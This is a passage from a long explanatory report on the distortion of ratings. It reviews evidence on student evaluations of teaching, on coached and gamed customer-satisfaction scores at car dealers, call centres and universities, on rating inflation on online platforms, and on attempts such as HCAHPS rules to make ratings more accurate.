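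But the project mostly measured learning by tests in the same school year. University ratings also do reasonably well by a similar standard, because students of highly rated teachers at the Air Force Academy did better in the current course. The school results are good evidence that pupils can recognise teaching that raises this year's scores, but much weaker evidence about whether they can recognise teaching that helps them two years later.

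### What the harm could consist of

All these studies compare teachers with one another. When Carrell and West write that some professors harm later achievement, they mean that students did worse later than they would have with a different professor, though the students may still have learned a good deal of calculus.

Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have stuck closely to the material on the exam while senior ones taught more broadly. Sticking to the exam would have been easy, because every professor received a copy in advance. Teaching to the test could explain why the lecturers' students did well in calculus and worse later, but it fits the results at the other universities less well. At the Naval Academy, instructors who raised scores on common exams, which other people marked, also improved their students' follow-on results, and the gains at Phoenix lasted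 too.

Insler and colleagues instead blame low standards. They compared instructors whose students did equally well on the final exam but received different course grades. Students of the more generous graders did worse in the next course. Insler and colleagues think an easy grade misleads students about how hard the subject is and how much they need to study. The effect was about 75% larger in history and political science, where courses build less on one another, than in mathematics and science. Poor study habits would explain this pattern better than missed material would. However, instructors in history and political science also controlled the final exam, which made it harder to separate generous grading from good teaching.

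Generous grading can't explain the Air Force results, because calculus professors did not control their own students' grades. They could still have demanded less work in class or made the subject seem easier than it was.

A bad teacher could also look good by this measure if students who got a disappointing grade worked harder afterwards. Carrell and West mention this possibility, and Braga and colleagues tested it by adjusting for students' earlier grades. Their estimates of teachers' effectiveness changed little, so extra effort after a bad grade probably doesn't explain the Bocconi result.

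The effect of a university rewarding ratings depends on which explanation is right. If students resent being made to work, as in the Bocconi model, even a tiny reward could make teaching worse, as in the earlier worked example where raters disliked quality. But if students merely fail to notice lasting learning, as the 2008 Air Force results suggest, a small reward might do no damage.

The Naval Academy results suggest that how teachers respond to a reward for good ratings matters more than the reward itself. Teachers could raise their ratings by being clearer while demanding as much work, which could help students later, or by cutting the reading list, which could hurt them. Teachers at Texas Tech have a reason to do one or the other, since instructors without a permanent post were noticeably less likely to keep their jobs if their ratings were in the bottom 5%. But none of these studies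 varied what teachers stood to gain from a good rating, so they can't show which response is more common.

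## Experiments on lecturers' expressiveness and students' sense of learning

Lecturers who speak well may also prepare better material, so comparing real teachers can't show whether students are rewarding the delivery or the material. Experimenters can separate the two by keeping the material the same and changing only the delivery.

### The Dr Fox lecture

In the most famous experiment on lecturers' delivery, in 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware (later known for his work on patient surveys) and Frank Donnelly hired a Hollywood actor to lecture on mathematical game theory in medical education, a subject he knew nothing about. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on mathematics and human behaviour. He worked from a five-page magazine article and, as instructed, filled the hour with irrelevant jokes, contradictions and vague references.

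Armstrong (1980) reports a total audience of 55 people over three occasions, including psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues) reports that over 90% found the talk interesting and well organised and said it made them think. Nobody reported suspecting a hoax.

The experiment had no control group that heard the same nonsense in a dull voice, or a real lecture delivered with the same charm, so the high ratings could have come from the speaker's credentials or from politeness to a guest. Naftulin's team also didn't test what anyone had learned. Walker adds, in a commentary on the study, that the team never asked whether the audience had understood the talk. People can truthfully call a lecture stimulating without believing they learned anything from it.

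Peer and Babad (2014) repeated the Doctor Fox experiment in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, and students again enjoyed the lecture. But they did not think they had learned anything, as Kurtz (2014) reports in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*. The original lecture is therefore good evidence that people can enjoy a talk with no content, but not that they mistake it for a real one.

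### Separating delivery from content

Ware and Reed Williams ran a better experiment in 1975. They showed 207 students lectures that varied separately in how expressive the lecturer was and how much of the subject the lecture covered. The students then rated the lecture and took a 26-item test. Discover Magazine's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* reprints the abstract.

Students who saw an expressive lecture gave it higher ratings, but they also did about 10% better on the test. Students who saw a lecture with more content did better on the test too. They rated it higher than a lecture with less content when the delivery was flat, but not when the lecturer was expressive.

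The 1975 results suggest that w, the weight of quality in the rating in the earlier worked example, differs between lecturers. Cutting content lowers a lively lecturer's ratings only slightly, so a bonus tied to ratings would give that lecturer less reason to prepare thoroughly than it would give a dull one.

Later experiments confirmed that expressive delivery raises ratings but had mixed results on test scores. Carpenter and colleagues list three from the 1970s that found no significant gain in scores, and one from 1977 that again found a gain of about 10%. In another 1977 experiment, an enthusiastic lecturer who often used the blackboard improved quiz results only among students who believed the lecturer was inexperienced.

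Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry reviewed this research in 1982. They concluded that expressiveness had a large effect on ratings and a small effect on achievement, and that the reverse was true of content. The sizes of these effects depend on how much the experimenters chose to vary expressiveness and content. Real lecturers may differ less in charm than one actor's deliberately charming and dull performances do, so the experiments can't show how much of the variation in ordinary ratings comes from delivery.

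### One script delivered two ways

In the early experiments, lecturers often told jokes and stories only in the expressive version, so the two versions weren't quite the same lecture. In 2013 Shana Carpenter and three colleagues removed this difference by having one instructor deliver the same script twice. In the fluent version, she stood facing the camera and spoke smoothly without notes. In the halting version, she hunched over a desk, read from notes and stumbled over words.

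Students gave the fluent instructor an average rating of 4.2 out of 5 and the halting one 1.5. Those who saw the fluent version expected to remember about twice as much as they actually did, while those who saw the halting version predicted their scores fairly accurately. The two groups remembered about the same amount. But each video lasted only about a minute and contained ten simple ideas, so students had little time to get bored.

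Carpenter and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments with a 22-minute lecture on signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a real signal from noise. Students saw animated slides and heard the instructor but did not see her. Witherby and Carpenter then used the same recordings in *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students’ Online Learning*, with students who watched on their own computers. The table gives results for the fluent lecture first and the halting lecture second.

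| Experiment | Students | Time of test | Predicted score | Actual score | Gap in effectiveness rating (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues, 1 | 70 | Straight away | 62%, 62% | 66%, 65% | 1.26 |
| Carpenter and colleagues, 2 | 102 | After 10 minutes | 44%, 48% | 56%, 62% | 0.53 |
| Carpenter and colleagues, 3 | 91 | Next day | 63%, 57% | 60%, 52% | 1.14 |
| Witherby and Carpenter, 1 | 112 | Straight away | 53%, 48% | 61%, 54% | 0.59 |
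| Witherby and Carpenter, 2 | 214 | Straight away | 54%, 52% | 56%, 55% | 0.62 |

Only the next-day test showed a significant difference in learning, and it favoured the fluent lecture. Combining the five experiments gives an average gain of about two percentage points from fluent delivery, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 5. Even the top of that range is about a quarter of a standard deviation, much less than the effect on ratings. All five used the same instructor, talk and test, so another lecturer or subject might give a different result.

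The longer lecture mostly removed the overconfidence seen in 2013. Students in the fluent group did not predict significantly higher scores in any of the five experiments, although they rated their learning higher in three of them. However, Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues did find more confidence after a fluent 31-minute lecture (*Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*).

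One explanation is that students considered more than the instructor's manner. In the third experiment, more than half said they had based their prediction largely on the difficulty of the material. Among the minority who relied on the instructor, only those who heard the fluent version were overconfident. That comparison involves groups of only 12 and 21 students, and they reported what they had relied on after hearing different lectures, so it loses much of the benefit of random assignment.

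A lecturer's accent can have a similar effect. In a 2016 experiment that Witherby and Carpenter describe, students learned equally well from identical lectures by a native English speaker and a speaker with a foreign accent, but they rated the native speaker the more effective teacher. A university that rewarded high ratings would penalise the other lecturer for an accent that had not reduced students' learning.

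### Learning more and feeling it less

In all these experiments, delivery changed ratings much more than it changed learning. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) found a bigger problem in two introductory physics courses at Harvard, where students gave lower ratings to the classes that taught them more.

The researchers randomly divided 149 students into two groups for two classes near the end of term. One group had an active class on static equilibrium and then a lecture on fluids, and the other studied the same topics with the formats swapped. Two instructors each taught one class of each type. Differences in student ability or instructor skill therefore could not easily explain the results.

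Both groups got the same handouts, problems and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved each problem while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried to solve each problem in small groups, and then the instructor explained the same solution. Each class ended with a survey and a 12-question test. The researcher who wrote the tests worked from a list of learning objectives and had not seen the teaching materials.

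Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after active classes than after lectures, but their sense of having learned was 0.56 standard deviations lower. These differences would move a student from the 50th percentile after a lecture to the 68th for learning and the 29th for the sense of having learned. Students also rated the teaching in lectures more highly and were keener to have all their physics courses taught as lectures.

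What Deslauriers and colleagues call a negative correlation between feeling and learning is a difference between two ways of teaching. Within a single class, the students who feel they have learned most may well be right. In Carpenter's three experiments with the longer lecture, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.30 to 0.44 within each group. But universities use ratings to compare teachers, and ratings based on the Harvard students' feeling of learning would have favoured the less effective class.

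Other studies suggest that this reversal depends on the students and the class:

- In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. This was a survey, so the courses may have differed in other ways.
- Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to take part in an experiment or just hear about it. Taking part went with more knowledge and confidence but not with better evaluations. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire.
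- In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial with a design like Harvard's, students felt they learned more in the active sessions.

The medical students already had degrees, and the trial's researchers suggest that experienced students may judge their own learning better. The Harvard data partly support this, since students' sense of their learning matched their test scores more closely if they had started with a better grasp of physics. But the medical students may instead have been more used to working in groups, or their sessions may have been better run.

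### Ease mistaken for learning

Students can't observe their own learning directly, so they judge it partly by how easily they followed the explanation, a clue psychologists call fluency. A student who watches an expert solve a problem sees each step follow from the last and can conclude that she could do it herself. She would find out what she doesn't understand by trying the problem first.

Interviews with 17 of the Harvard students fit this account. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, 14 described frustration or confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. None complained about working in groups. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow.

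Deslauriers and colleagues also found that students who agreed that the instructor "was effective at teaching" felt they had learned more, and that after allowing for this answer, the type of class made no difference to how much students felt they had learned. They treat the answer as a measure of fluency because students they interviewed took the question to be about clarity, organisation and flow. I find the correlation less convincing than the interviews. A student who feels she learned a lot is likely to call the teacher effective for that reason, so the two answers would be correlated even if fluency had no effect.

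Experiments outside the lecture hall show similar mistakes. In studies that Carpenter and colleagues cite, people expected to remember words better when they saw them in larger type, but they did not. People also tend to remember more in the long run when they spread their study over several sessions instead of repeating everything at once. Yet students who had tried both methods and learned more from spreading out their study still believed that repetition had worked better.

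Difficulty helps students learn only if it makes them do useful work. Solving a physics problem does this, but a halting lecture mostly makes them wait for the next word. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* cites research for and against the claim that people think more carefully when information is harder to process.

*Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (Improve with Metacognition, 2016) expresses doubt that contrived laboratory effects of this kind matter much to real students, and recommends studying realistic differences such as the lecturer's delivery. Witherby and Carpenter's second experiment supports that advice. They made the slides harder to read for half of the students. Those students noticed the poor picture but learned as much as the others and rated the instructor no lower.

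### The cookie trial

Ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to how easy a class is to follow. According to Tes' *Giving out biscuits improves teacher ratings*, a medical teacher gave the same talk in summer and winter and got much better ratings in December, when he brought chocolate. In *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching* (2018), Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues tested whether the chocolate was responsible.

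Researchers randomly divided 118 medical students into 20 groups for a session on emergency medicine, and gave ten of the groups 500 grams of chocolate cookies to share. The same teachers taught the groups with and without cookies. Students with cookies gave the teachers an average of 113.4 points, compared with 109.2 from the others, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. They also rated the course material 0.66 standard deviations higher, although it was identical. The total scores they gave the course were only about 3% higher (224.5 against 217.2), but this was half a standard deviation because most students gave similar scores.

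*Availability of Cookies During an Academic Course Session Affects Evaluation of Teaching*, a post by an economist on the blog Supply Side Liberal, calls the evidence suggestive and asks for a much larger trial. The study had only two teachers, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, so they could have tried several analyses and reported the one with the best result.

Another weakness is that the researchers gave cookies to whole groups. The published significance levels match a calculation that treats the 112 students who returned the form as independent, but students in the same group talk to each other and share a mood. If 20% of the variation in scores came from differences between groups, the uncertainty would be about 40% larger, and the difference in total scores would no longer be significant, though the difference in ratings of the teachers still would be.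 The teachers could presumably also see the cookies and may have been more cheerful in those sessions.

### Where a better delivery helps

Good delivery probably helps students more in real courses than in experiments that hold everything else fixed, because students can skip a dull lecture while laboratory participants have to sit through it. BPS Research Digest's *Engaging lecturers can breed overconfidence* (2013) raised this objection to the one-minute videos, and added that students' minds might wander during a longer talk.

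There is some evidence for both. In Witherby and Carpenter's second experiment, students rated their likelihood of watching the lectures regularly at 3.25 out of 5 after hearing the fluent instructor and 2.59 after hearing the halting one. The difference was smaller and not significant in their first experiment, and students don't always do what they say they will. In Carpenter's next-day experiment, the fluent group reported slightly more motivation to learn, a marginally significant difference, and was also the only group to score significantly higher on the test.

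So a lecturer who rehearses to raise ratings might help students a little, but one who drops group problems for a smooth lecture would probably teach them less. Deslauriers and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of instructors who tried active teaching went back to lecturing, many because students complained.

Universities can make that less likely by explaining the method to students. At the start of another physics course, a Harvard instructor spent 20 minutes presenting the evidence that students learn more in active classes, even when those classes feel less productive. By the end of term, over 65% of students said their opinion of active learning had improved. There was no comparison group, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway after a few months of practice.

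## Reports, surveys and court cases on coached customer-satisfaction scores

Some car dealers, call centres and university staff have tried to raise their scores without changing the service. They use score coaching, which means telling raters which score to give or begging them for it, and selective solicitation, which means steering surveys towards satisfied customers.

Most accounts of these practices come from insiders and the trade press. They can show that a practice exists, but rarely how common it is. *Gaming the Score* (Grayson, 2026), a guide from the polling company Ipsos, describes seven ways to game a survey, including offering discounts for high scores and colouring the low end of the scale red. Grayson calls the problem all too common but gives no figures.

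### Why car salespeople want a perfect ten

Car dealers often tie their salespeople's pay to the customer satisfaction index (CSI). *Karl Knauz Motors Decision* (2013), from a US labour-board case about a BMW dealership, lists three parts of a salesperson's pay: a quarter of the profit on each car, a bonus for selling at least 12 cars a month, and an element based on the CSI.

In *Why Car Salespeople Beg for Top Customer Survey Scores*, Matt Jones, who spent 12 years in car sales, writes that dealerships commonly set a customer satisfaction index (CSI) target of 95% or more, and that a salesperson who misses it can lose a bonus worth over a third of her earnings. If six customers score her at 95% and a seventh at 90%, her average is 94% and she misses the target. A former sales manager told Jones that it could take 15 perfect surveys to make up for a bad one. Fifteen would bring the average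 back to exactly 95% if the bad survey scored 20%.

The dealership has money at stake too. *GM dealers tamper with customer satisfaction surveys* (2007), a news item reposted on a car forum, reports that General Motors' quarterly bonuses for sales and survey scores could reach six figures. The company adjusted one quarter's scores after finding that dealers had tampered with the surveys.

Tyler Corder, who heads a group of 25 dealerships, complains in WardsAuto's *Dealers Unhappy With Satisfaction Surveys* that many car makers give no credit for any answer below "completely satisfied". He also says staff at some dealerships enter a wrong address for buyers they know are unhappy, so the survey never arrives. He denies that his own dealerships do this.

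Economic theory predicts side payments for high scores, and some car dealers and buyers propose them. A business professor told the Los Angeles Times that a car salesman had offered him free floor mats for a positive rating (*Customer surveys have taken over the world*, 2020). Jones says that some buyers promise great scores in return for a better deal.

### How many buyers report coaching

The most detailed count dates from May 2007, when TrueDelta, a website that surveys car owners about reliability, asked about 7,000 of its American and Canadian members how dealers had handled the car makers' surveys. TrueDelta's *Automobile Dealer Sales Experience Survey Survey* (2007) reports 1,728 responses. Buyers could choose more than one answer.

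| What the salesperson or manager did | Share of buyers |
|---|---|
| Asked to fix any problems instead of having the buyer report them | 36% |
| Asked for perfect scores without begging | 28% |
| Said a bonus depended on perfect scores | 9% |
| Begged for perfect scores | 8% |
| Asked to watch while the buyer filled in the form | 2% |
| Asked for the blank form, to fill it in themselves | 2% |
| Offered a gift for cooperating | 2% |

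About 12% of those who completed a car maker's survey said the dealer's remarks had made them give higher scores, and roughly 3% said the remarks had made them give lower ones. Since 36% gave all perfect scores, people who admitted raising their scores could make up at most a third of that group. The true effect may be larger, because people don't like to admit that a salesman influenced them.

The respondents were volunteers, and 93% of them were men. People with a bad experience may also have been more eager to reply, although TrueDelta found that the worst practices were much rarer than the stories about them suggested.

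Brands whose salespeople more often asked or begged for perfect scores did not consistently get more of them. At BMW, 63% of salespeople asked or begged for perfect scores and 67% of buyers gave them. At Nissan the figures were 50% and 23%, and at Chrysler 19% and 43%. Each brand had only 42 to 70 responses, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Dealers with poor scores may also beg more, which would hide any effect of begging on scores.

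Two companies with a commercial interest in the subject have produced very different figures. MaritzCX, which runs surveys for car makers, said that only 3% of consumers in a study for one maker were influenced by what a salesperson told them. Callvu, which sells software that lets customers avoid talking to staff, reports in *Salespeople and Customer-Service Reps Are Pressing Consumers to Give High Satisfaction Ratings* (2024) that more than half of 625 Americans had felt pressure to rate customer service more highly than it deserved. Both figures can be right, because Callvu asked about pressure at any company, and many people who feel pressure don't give in to it.

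### The Subaru lawsuit

Subaru of America sued a Californian dealership, alleging that it had faked more than 200 customer surveys (Coe, 2015, *Subaru Says Calif. Dealership Forged Customer Surveys*). According to a news story republished by dealerELITE, Subaru filed the suit against South Coast Subaru on 6 February 2015 in the federal court for the Central District of California.

According to the complaint, 12 employees of the South Coast dealership gave Subaru false email addresses for customers so that the surveys would come to them. They filled in 224 surveys in 2014, often together over lunch, and earned the dealership undeserved bonuses. Subaru traced the answers to an internet address at another dealership with the same owner. South Coast had entered a remediation programme for low scores in November 2012 and left it in 2013 after its scores improved.

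The employees allegedly used this method when a customer's paperwork had no valid email address. If so, they were adding invented happy customers, while genuine surveys still reached unhappy ones. Jalopnik's *Subaru Claims Dealership Falsified Customer Surveys To Avoid Termination* quotes Subaru's complaint that it "will likely never know" how satisfied the dealership's customers really were.

All three reports describe Subaru's allegations, not a court's findings. A lawyer who represents dealers told the reporter that car makers and dealers usually settle such disputes privately, so the scarcity of court cases is weak evidence of how common forgery is.

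### The Net Promoter Score and its creator

*Why CEOs Are Embracing 'Net Promoter Score' As A Performance Metric* (Low, 2019) reproduces a May 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation of the Net Promoter Score (NPS) by Khadeeja Safdar and Inti Pacheco. The reporters searched transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls. In 2018, 50 companies mentioned the score more than 150 times in total, over four times as many mentions as five years earlier. In all the mentions the reporters tracked, no executive said the score had fallen. Some scores must have fallen, so executives presumably chose which ones to mention.

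The Journal also reported doubts about what the score predicts. Timothy Keiningham, a marketing professor, had co-written two studies in 2007 that found the score no better than other survey measures at predicting revenue or customers' behaviour. A 2015 study of 80,000 customers found that changes in people's scores were almost unrelated to how they divided their spending. Some companies told the Journal that their scores tracked revenue, but none would release the data.

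The article's evidence of gaming is anecdotal. The electronics chain Best Buy used the score in setting bonuses, and its employees traded tips on Reddit. Some told customers that their pay depended on the answer, and some reminded only the happiest customers to take the survey.

Fred Reichheld, who created the score, told the Journal that using it to set bonuses was "completely bogus". In Bain & Company's *The Dubious Argument Against NPS*, he replied that he had designed it to help companies learn from customers, and that making the score the objective leads to manipulation. He thinks front-line employees' pay should almost never depend on it. In another article for Bain & Company, he describes a good repairman who fixed his dishwasher and said "10s are good" as he left. Reichheld blames the repairman's bosses for a system that made him beg for a score he had already earned.

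Reichheld's firm advises companies on using the NPS, so he has an interest in blaming its users. But his firm's work also makes his admission that few companies use it well more credible. His remedy may not go far enough, because managers whose bonuses depend on the score can still pressure staff whose pay is fixed. American Express, Citigroup and Best Buy all listed the score as a criterion for executives' pay. A former Best Buy employee said managers railed at staff when bad comments came in.

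### Leaving out the unhappy customers

Choosing which customers to survey can change an NPS greatly without anyone giving a false answer. Suppose 50 of a company's 100 customers are promoters (who answer 9 or 10), 20 are passives (7 or 8) and 30 are detractors (0 to 6). If all 100 answer, the score is 50 − 30 = 20.

Now suppose an employee leaves 20 of the detractors off the mailing list. Of the 80 customers who remain, 62.5% are promoters and 12.5% are detractors, so the score is 50. The company could reach 50 honestly by turning all 30 detractors into passives.

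| What the company does | Promoters | Passives | Detractors | NPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys everyone | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Leaves out 20 detractors | 50 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Turns every detractor into a passive | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Drawing the sample at random, as Best Buy did, does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the company surveys 1,000 customers in the same proportions, and 10% of each group normally reply. If employees remind only the promoters and this doubles their response rate, the company gets replies from 100 promoters, 20 passives and 30 detractors, and the score is 47 instead of 20.

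Small improvements are even easier to fake. In the example, leaving out three detractors from 100 responses would raise the score from 20 to almost 24. Best Buy listed a three-point rise in its NPS among its departing chief executive's achievements. Nothing suggests that Best Buy's score rose this way, but investors could not have checked, because companies seldom publish their response rates.

The score is also noisy. With 400 replies in these proportions, an NPS of 20 has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, compared with about 5 points for the share of promoters alone.

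### Call centres

Call-centre staff often take the blame for decisions they did not make. Adriana Bourgeois earned $10 an hour answering billing calls for the telephone company AT&T at a contractor in Louisiana. She told the Los Angeles Times that customers angry with the company could express it only by giving the employee a low rating. Her colleagues therefore presented a routine rebate, which every caller got, as a special favour. This made customers more likely to feel grateful.

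Other staff control who gets the survey. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline says some centres offer surveys only to callers whose problems they have solved. *An Egregious Case of Survey Begging*, a consultant's post on the Toister Solutions blog, describes a company with one support team for easy questions and another for hard ones. The first team learned to transfer any upset customer to the second, whose members then got the bad rating.

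Grayson adds that an employee who knows a survey will start at the end of a call may try to get an upset customer to hang up first. These reports are all anecdotes, and none includes a count of calls. They are plausible because the employee can tell how the customer feels and knows how to avoid the survey.

### Students and the reputation of their degree

British students rate their courses in the National Student Survey in their final year, and newspapers use the results to rank universities. In 2008 students at Kingston University recorded a senior lecturer in psychology urging them to inflate their answers. Newman (2008), in *Students urged to inflate national survey marks to improve job options*, reports that the lecturer told students who thought something deserved a four to "give it a five because that's what everybody else is doing". The lecturer also warned that no employer would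 want them if Kingston came bottom.

In its *Statement in response to National Student Survey complaint* (2008), Kingston University expresses regret, calls the remarks an isolated incident, and promises staff a script. Other universities had used milder versions of the argument. Attwood (2008), in *Probe ordered into 'manipulation'*, reports that London Metropolitan University's business school asked staff to show students a slide linking their answers to the reputation of their university and their award.

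Students may gain when their university rises in the rankings, whereas car buyers gain nothing from a dealer's higher score. The students therefore already had a reason to exaggerate, and the lecturer did not need to offer a gift. If students everywhere follow the same advice, the rankings change little and the survey becomes less informative.

Times Higher Education's *NSS manipulation claims ‘raise questions’ about data reliability* (2016) reported, based on a freedom of information request, that England's university funding council had investigated 30 allegations of manipulation in seven years. In six of them, staff were suspected of helping to complete the survey. Of the 27 investigations it finished, the council required action from the university in 17, found too little evidence in six, and suppressed a course's results in four.

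The council learned only of cases that someone reported, and it usually asked the accused university to investigate itself. Thirty allegations, few for a survey of hundreds of thousands of students a year, may therefore understate the problem. The share of online respondents who gave the same answer to every question rose from 1% in 2005 to 6.1% in 2014. One suggested reason is overzealous promotion by universities, though bored students would produce the same pattern.

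### Rising ratings on online platforms

The best measurements of inflated ratings come from an online labour market where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that the share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. The freelancers' work might have improved, so the researchers looked for other evidence of what employers thought of it.

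For ten months the site also asked employers for a private rating that neither the freelancer nor other employers could see. Private ratings fell over that period while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave four or more stars.

The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict star ratings from employers' written comments, using only comments from the site's early years. When they applied it to later comments, the predicted ratings rose less than half as much as the actual ones. The researchers attribute the rest of the rise to inflation. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If employers' comments also became kinder over time, the method understates the inflation.

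Filippas and colleagues explain the rise as a spiral. Freelancers lose work when they get a low public rating, and many employers don't want to cause that, so they round up. Once most freelancers have five stars, a four looks bad and does more damage, so employers who would have given a four give a five instead, which makes a four look even worse.

The site then provided a partial test by publishing averages of the private ratings. Each average combined ratings from several employers, so a freelancer usually couldn't tell who had given which. The private ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Fear of angering freelancers can't easily explain the rise, which suggests that employers were reluctant to harm them. In an earlier draft, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) point out that freelancers now also had a reason to ask for good private ratings,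 so coaching may have contributed.

The published version, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), reports rising ratings in five marketplaces, but the researchers could separate inflation from real improvement in only one. Their explanation is that ratings can lose information because raters know that somebody's income depends on them, even if no freelancer cheats or begs.

### When the service changes too

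Begging for a ten makes honest colleagues' scores look worse by comparison, but it doesn't change the service. Some other ways of protecting a score make the service worse. If an employee provokes an upset caller into hanging up, the caller gets no help, and if the employee transfers the caller needlessly, the caller has to explain the problem again. The sales manager who spoke to Jones sometimes refused to sell a car to a very unhappy customer for fear of the survey.

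The survey's questions can also count against a dealer for service that customers like. Alan Starling, a dealer who chaired the American dealers' association in 2003, told WardsAuto that many of his elderly customers liked to spend a whole morning choosing a car, and that his staff sometimes took them to lunch. The survey asked how long the purchase had taken, and the car maker objected to the answers.

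Pressure for high scores sometimes leads to better service. In TrueDelta's survey, dealers' most common tactic was to ask buyers to let them fix any problems, which helps buyers if the dealers follow through. A Honda dealership in Tennessee, which a customer accused of coaching buyers to give top marks, learned from its surveys that people disliked the shuttle van that took them home while their cars were being repaired. The manager began paying for Uber rides instead, and satisfaction scores rose. He could make the change only because some customers had complained despite any coaching.

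## Attempts to repair distorted ratings and their results

Organisations have tried to repair ratings by controlling who responds, reducing the consequences tied to scores, adding other measures, changing the service directly, punishing cheating, and temporarily hiding reviews. Researchers have run randomised experiments on new ways of contacting hospital patients and on a delay before Airbnb shows reviews. A few hospitals tracked satisfaction while they cut prescriptions. Most of the other repairs went into use without a test of whether they made ratings more accurate or improved the service.

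### Controlling who answers

HCAHPS has much stricter safeguards than the car makers' surveys. A hospital sends its list of discharged patients to a survey company, which keeps one patient per household and draws the sample. Approved companies handle 99.98% of the surveys, according to CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2025). A hospital that leaves patients off the list has to report how many and why, so a nurse can't easily keep an angry patient out of the sample.

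The rules also ban score coaching. CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024) forbids staff to wear badges saying "Always" or "10", to tell patients that the hospital hopes for a ten, or to offer anything in return for taking part. It also forbids posters saying "We want you to recommend us to family and friends". CMS's *Addendum to the HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2026) left these limits in place. Because the limits apply to every participating hospital, researchers have no comparison group for measuring how much coaching they prevent.

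CMS then adjusts the scores, because some patients give lower ratings for the same care. CMS's *Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = score + sum of [adjustment × (hospital's average − national average)]

CMS adds together adjustments for patients' age, education, language, health and other characteristics. For example, patients describe their health on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), and each step towards poor health makes them 5.12 percentage points less likely to rate the hospital 9 or 10. If a hospital's patients average half a step sicker than the nation's, CMS adds 0.5 × 5.12 = 2.56 points to its score. That is over two-fifths of the gap between the median hospital and one at the 75th percentile. Patients who planned their stay give higher ratings, so CMS subtracts 1.44 points from a hospital whose share of these patients is 20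 percentage points above average.

This adjustment has the same weakness as the mortality studies, because it relies on patients' own descriptions of their health. The formula adjusts scores less favorably for a hospital whose good care leaves patients feeling well than for one whose patients still feel ill.

Adjustment also can't recover the opinions of people who never reply. Elliott, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients*, randomly assigned 36,001 patients from 46 hospitals to six ways of receiving the survey. Response rates ranged from 22.1% by telephone alone to 36.5% by email, then letter, then telephone. Compared with letters alone, the combined method brought in 32% more completed surveys from white patients, 75% more from black patients and 90% more from Hispanic patients.

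Since January 2025, CMS has allowed hospitals to contact patients by email first. The trial is strong evidence that this gets answers from people the survey used to miss, but even with the best method, nearly two-thirds of patients didn't answer. Hospitals also have to pay for the extra rounds of contact, although Elliott and colleagues expect savings when patients answer online instead of by post or telephone.

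Companies could instead count everyone who doesn't reply as dissatisfied, as Reichheld and Rob Markey, his colleague at Bain, suggest in a Forbes article. They imagine a company with a Net Promoter Score of 50 among the 20% of customers who reply and −40 among the rest, which makes its true score 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (−40) = −22. If the company can't study the silent customers, they advise it to count all of them as detractors, or half as detractors and half as passives. The second option would give a score of −30, which is much closer to −22 than 50 is.

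The harsher rule would also remove the reward for hiding unhappy customers. In the earlier example, a company raised its score from 20 to 50 by leaving 20 detractors off the mailing list. If missing customers counted as detractors, its score would stay at 20.

However, the rule would penalise staff whose customers rarely answer surveys. *Do Differential Response Rates to Patient Surveys Between Organizations*, a study of English cancer patients, found that hospitals' response rates ranged from 38.9% to 77.4%. Differences between their patients explained 58% of that variation and chance another 32%, so little of it was within the hospitals' control.

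### Separating scores from pay

Reichheld thinks front-line pay should almost never depend on the Net Promoter Score, but Markey has been less strict. In a Harvard Business Review post, he warned that tying pay to scores encourages gaming, yet concluded that most companies should factor customer feedback into pay, from executives to front-line staff, once they have a reliable score that employees understand.

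If a company has tied pay to Net Promoter scores too early, Markey and Reichheld recommend in *Net Promoter®, Pay and Predictable (but Unintended) Consequences* that it break the link, carefully enough that staff don't misread the move. Their advice comes from consulting experience. A company with many branches could test it by ending the bonus at a random half of them and comparing how many customers come back in each group.

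Ending a satisfaction bonus can also do harm if salespeople keep their commission, because nothing then offsets the incentive to pressure customers into buying. The company may need to reduce the commission too.

Hospitals face a similar trade-off. When CMS removed the pain questions from its hospital patient survey, patients lost a standard way to report that nobody had discussed their pain with them.

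### Universities that reduced the role of ratings

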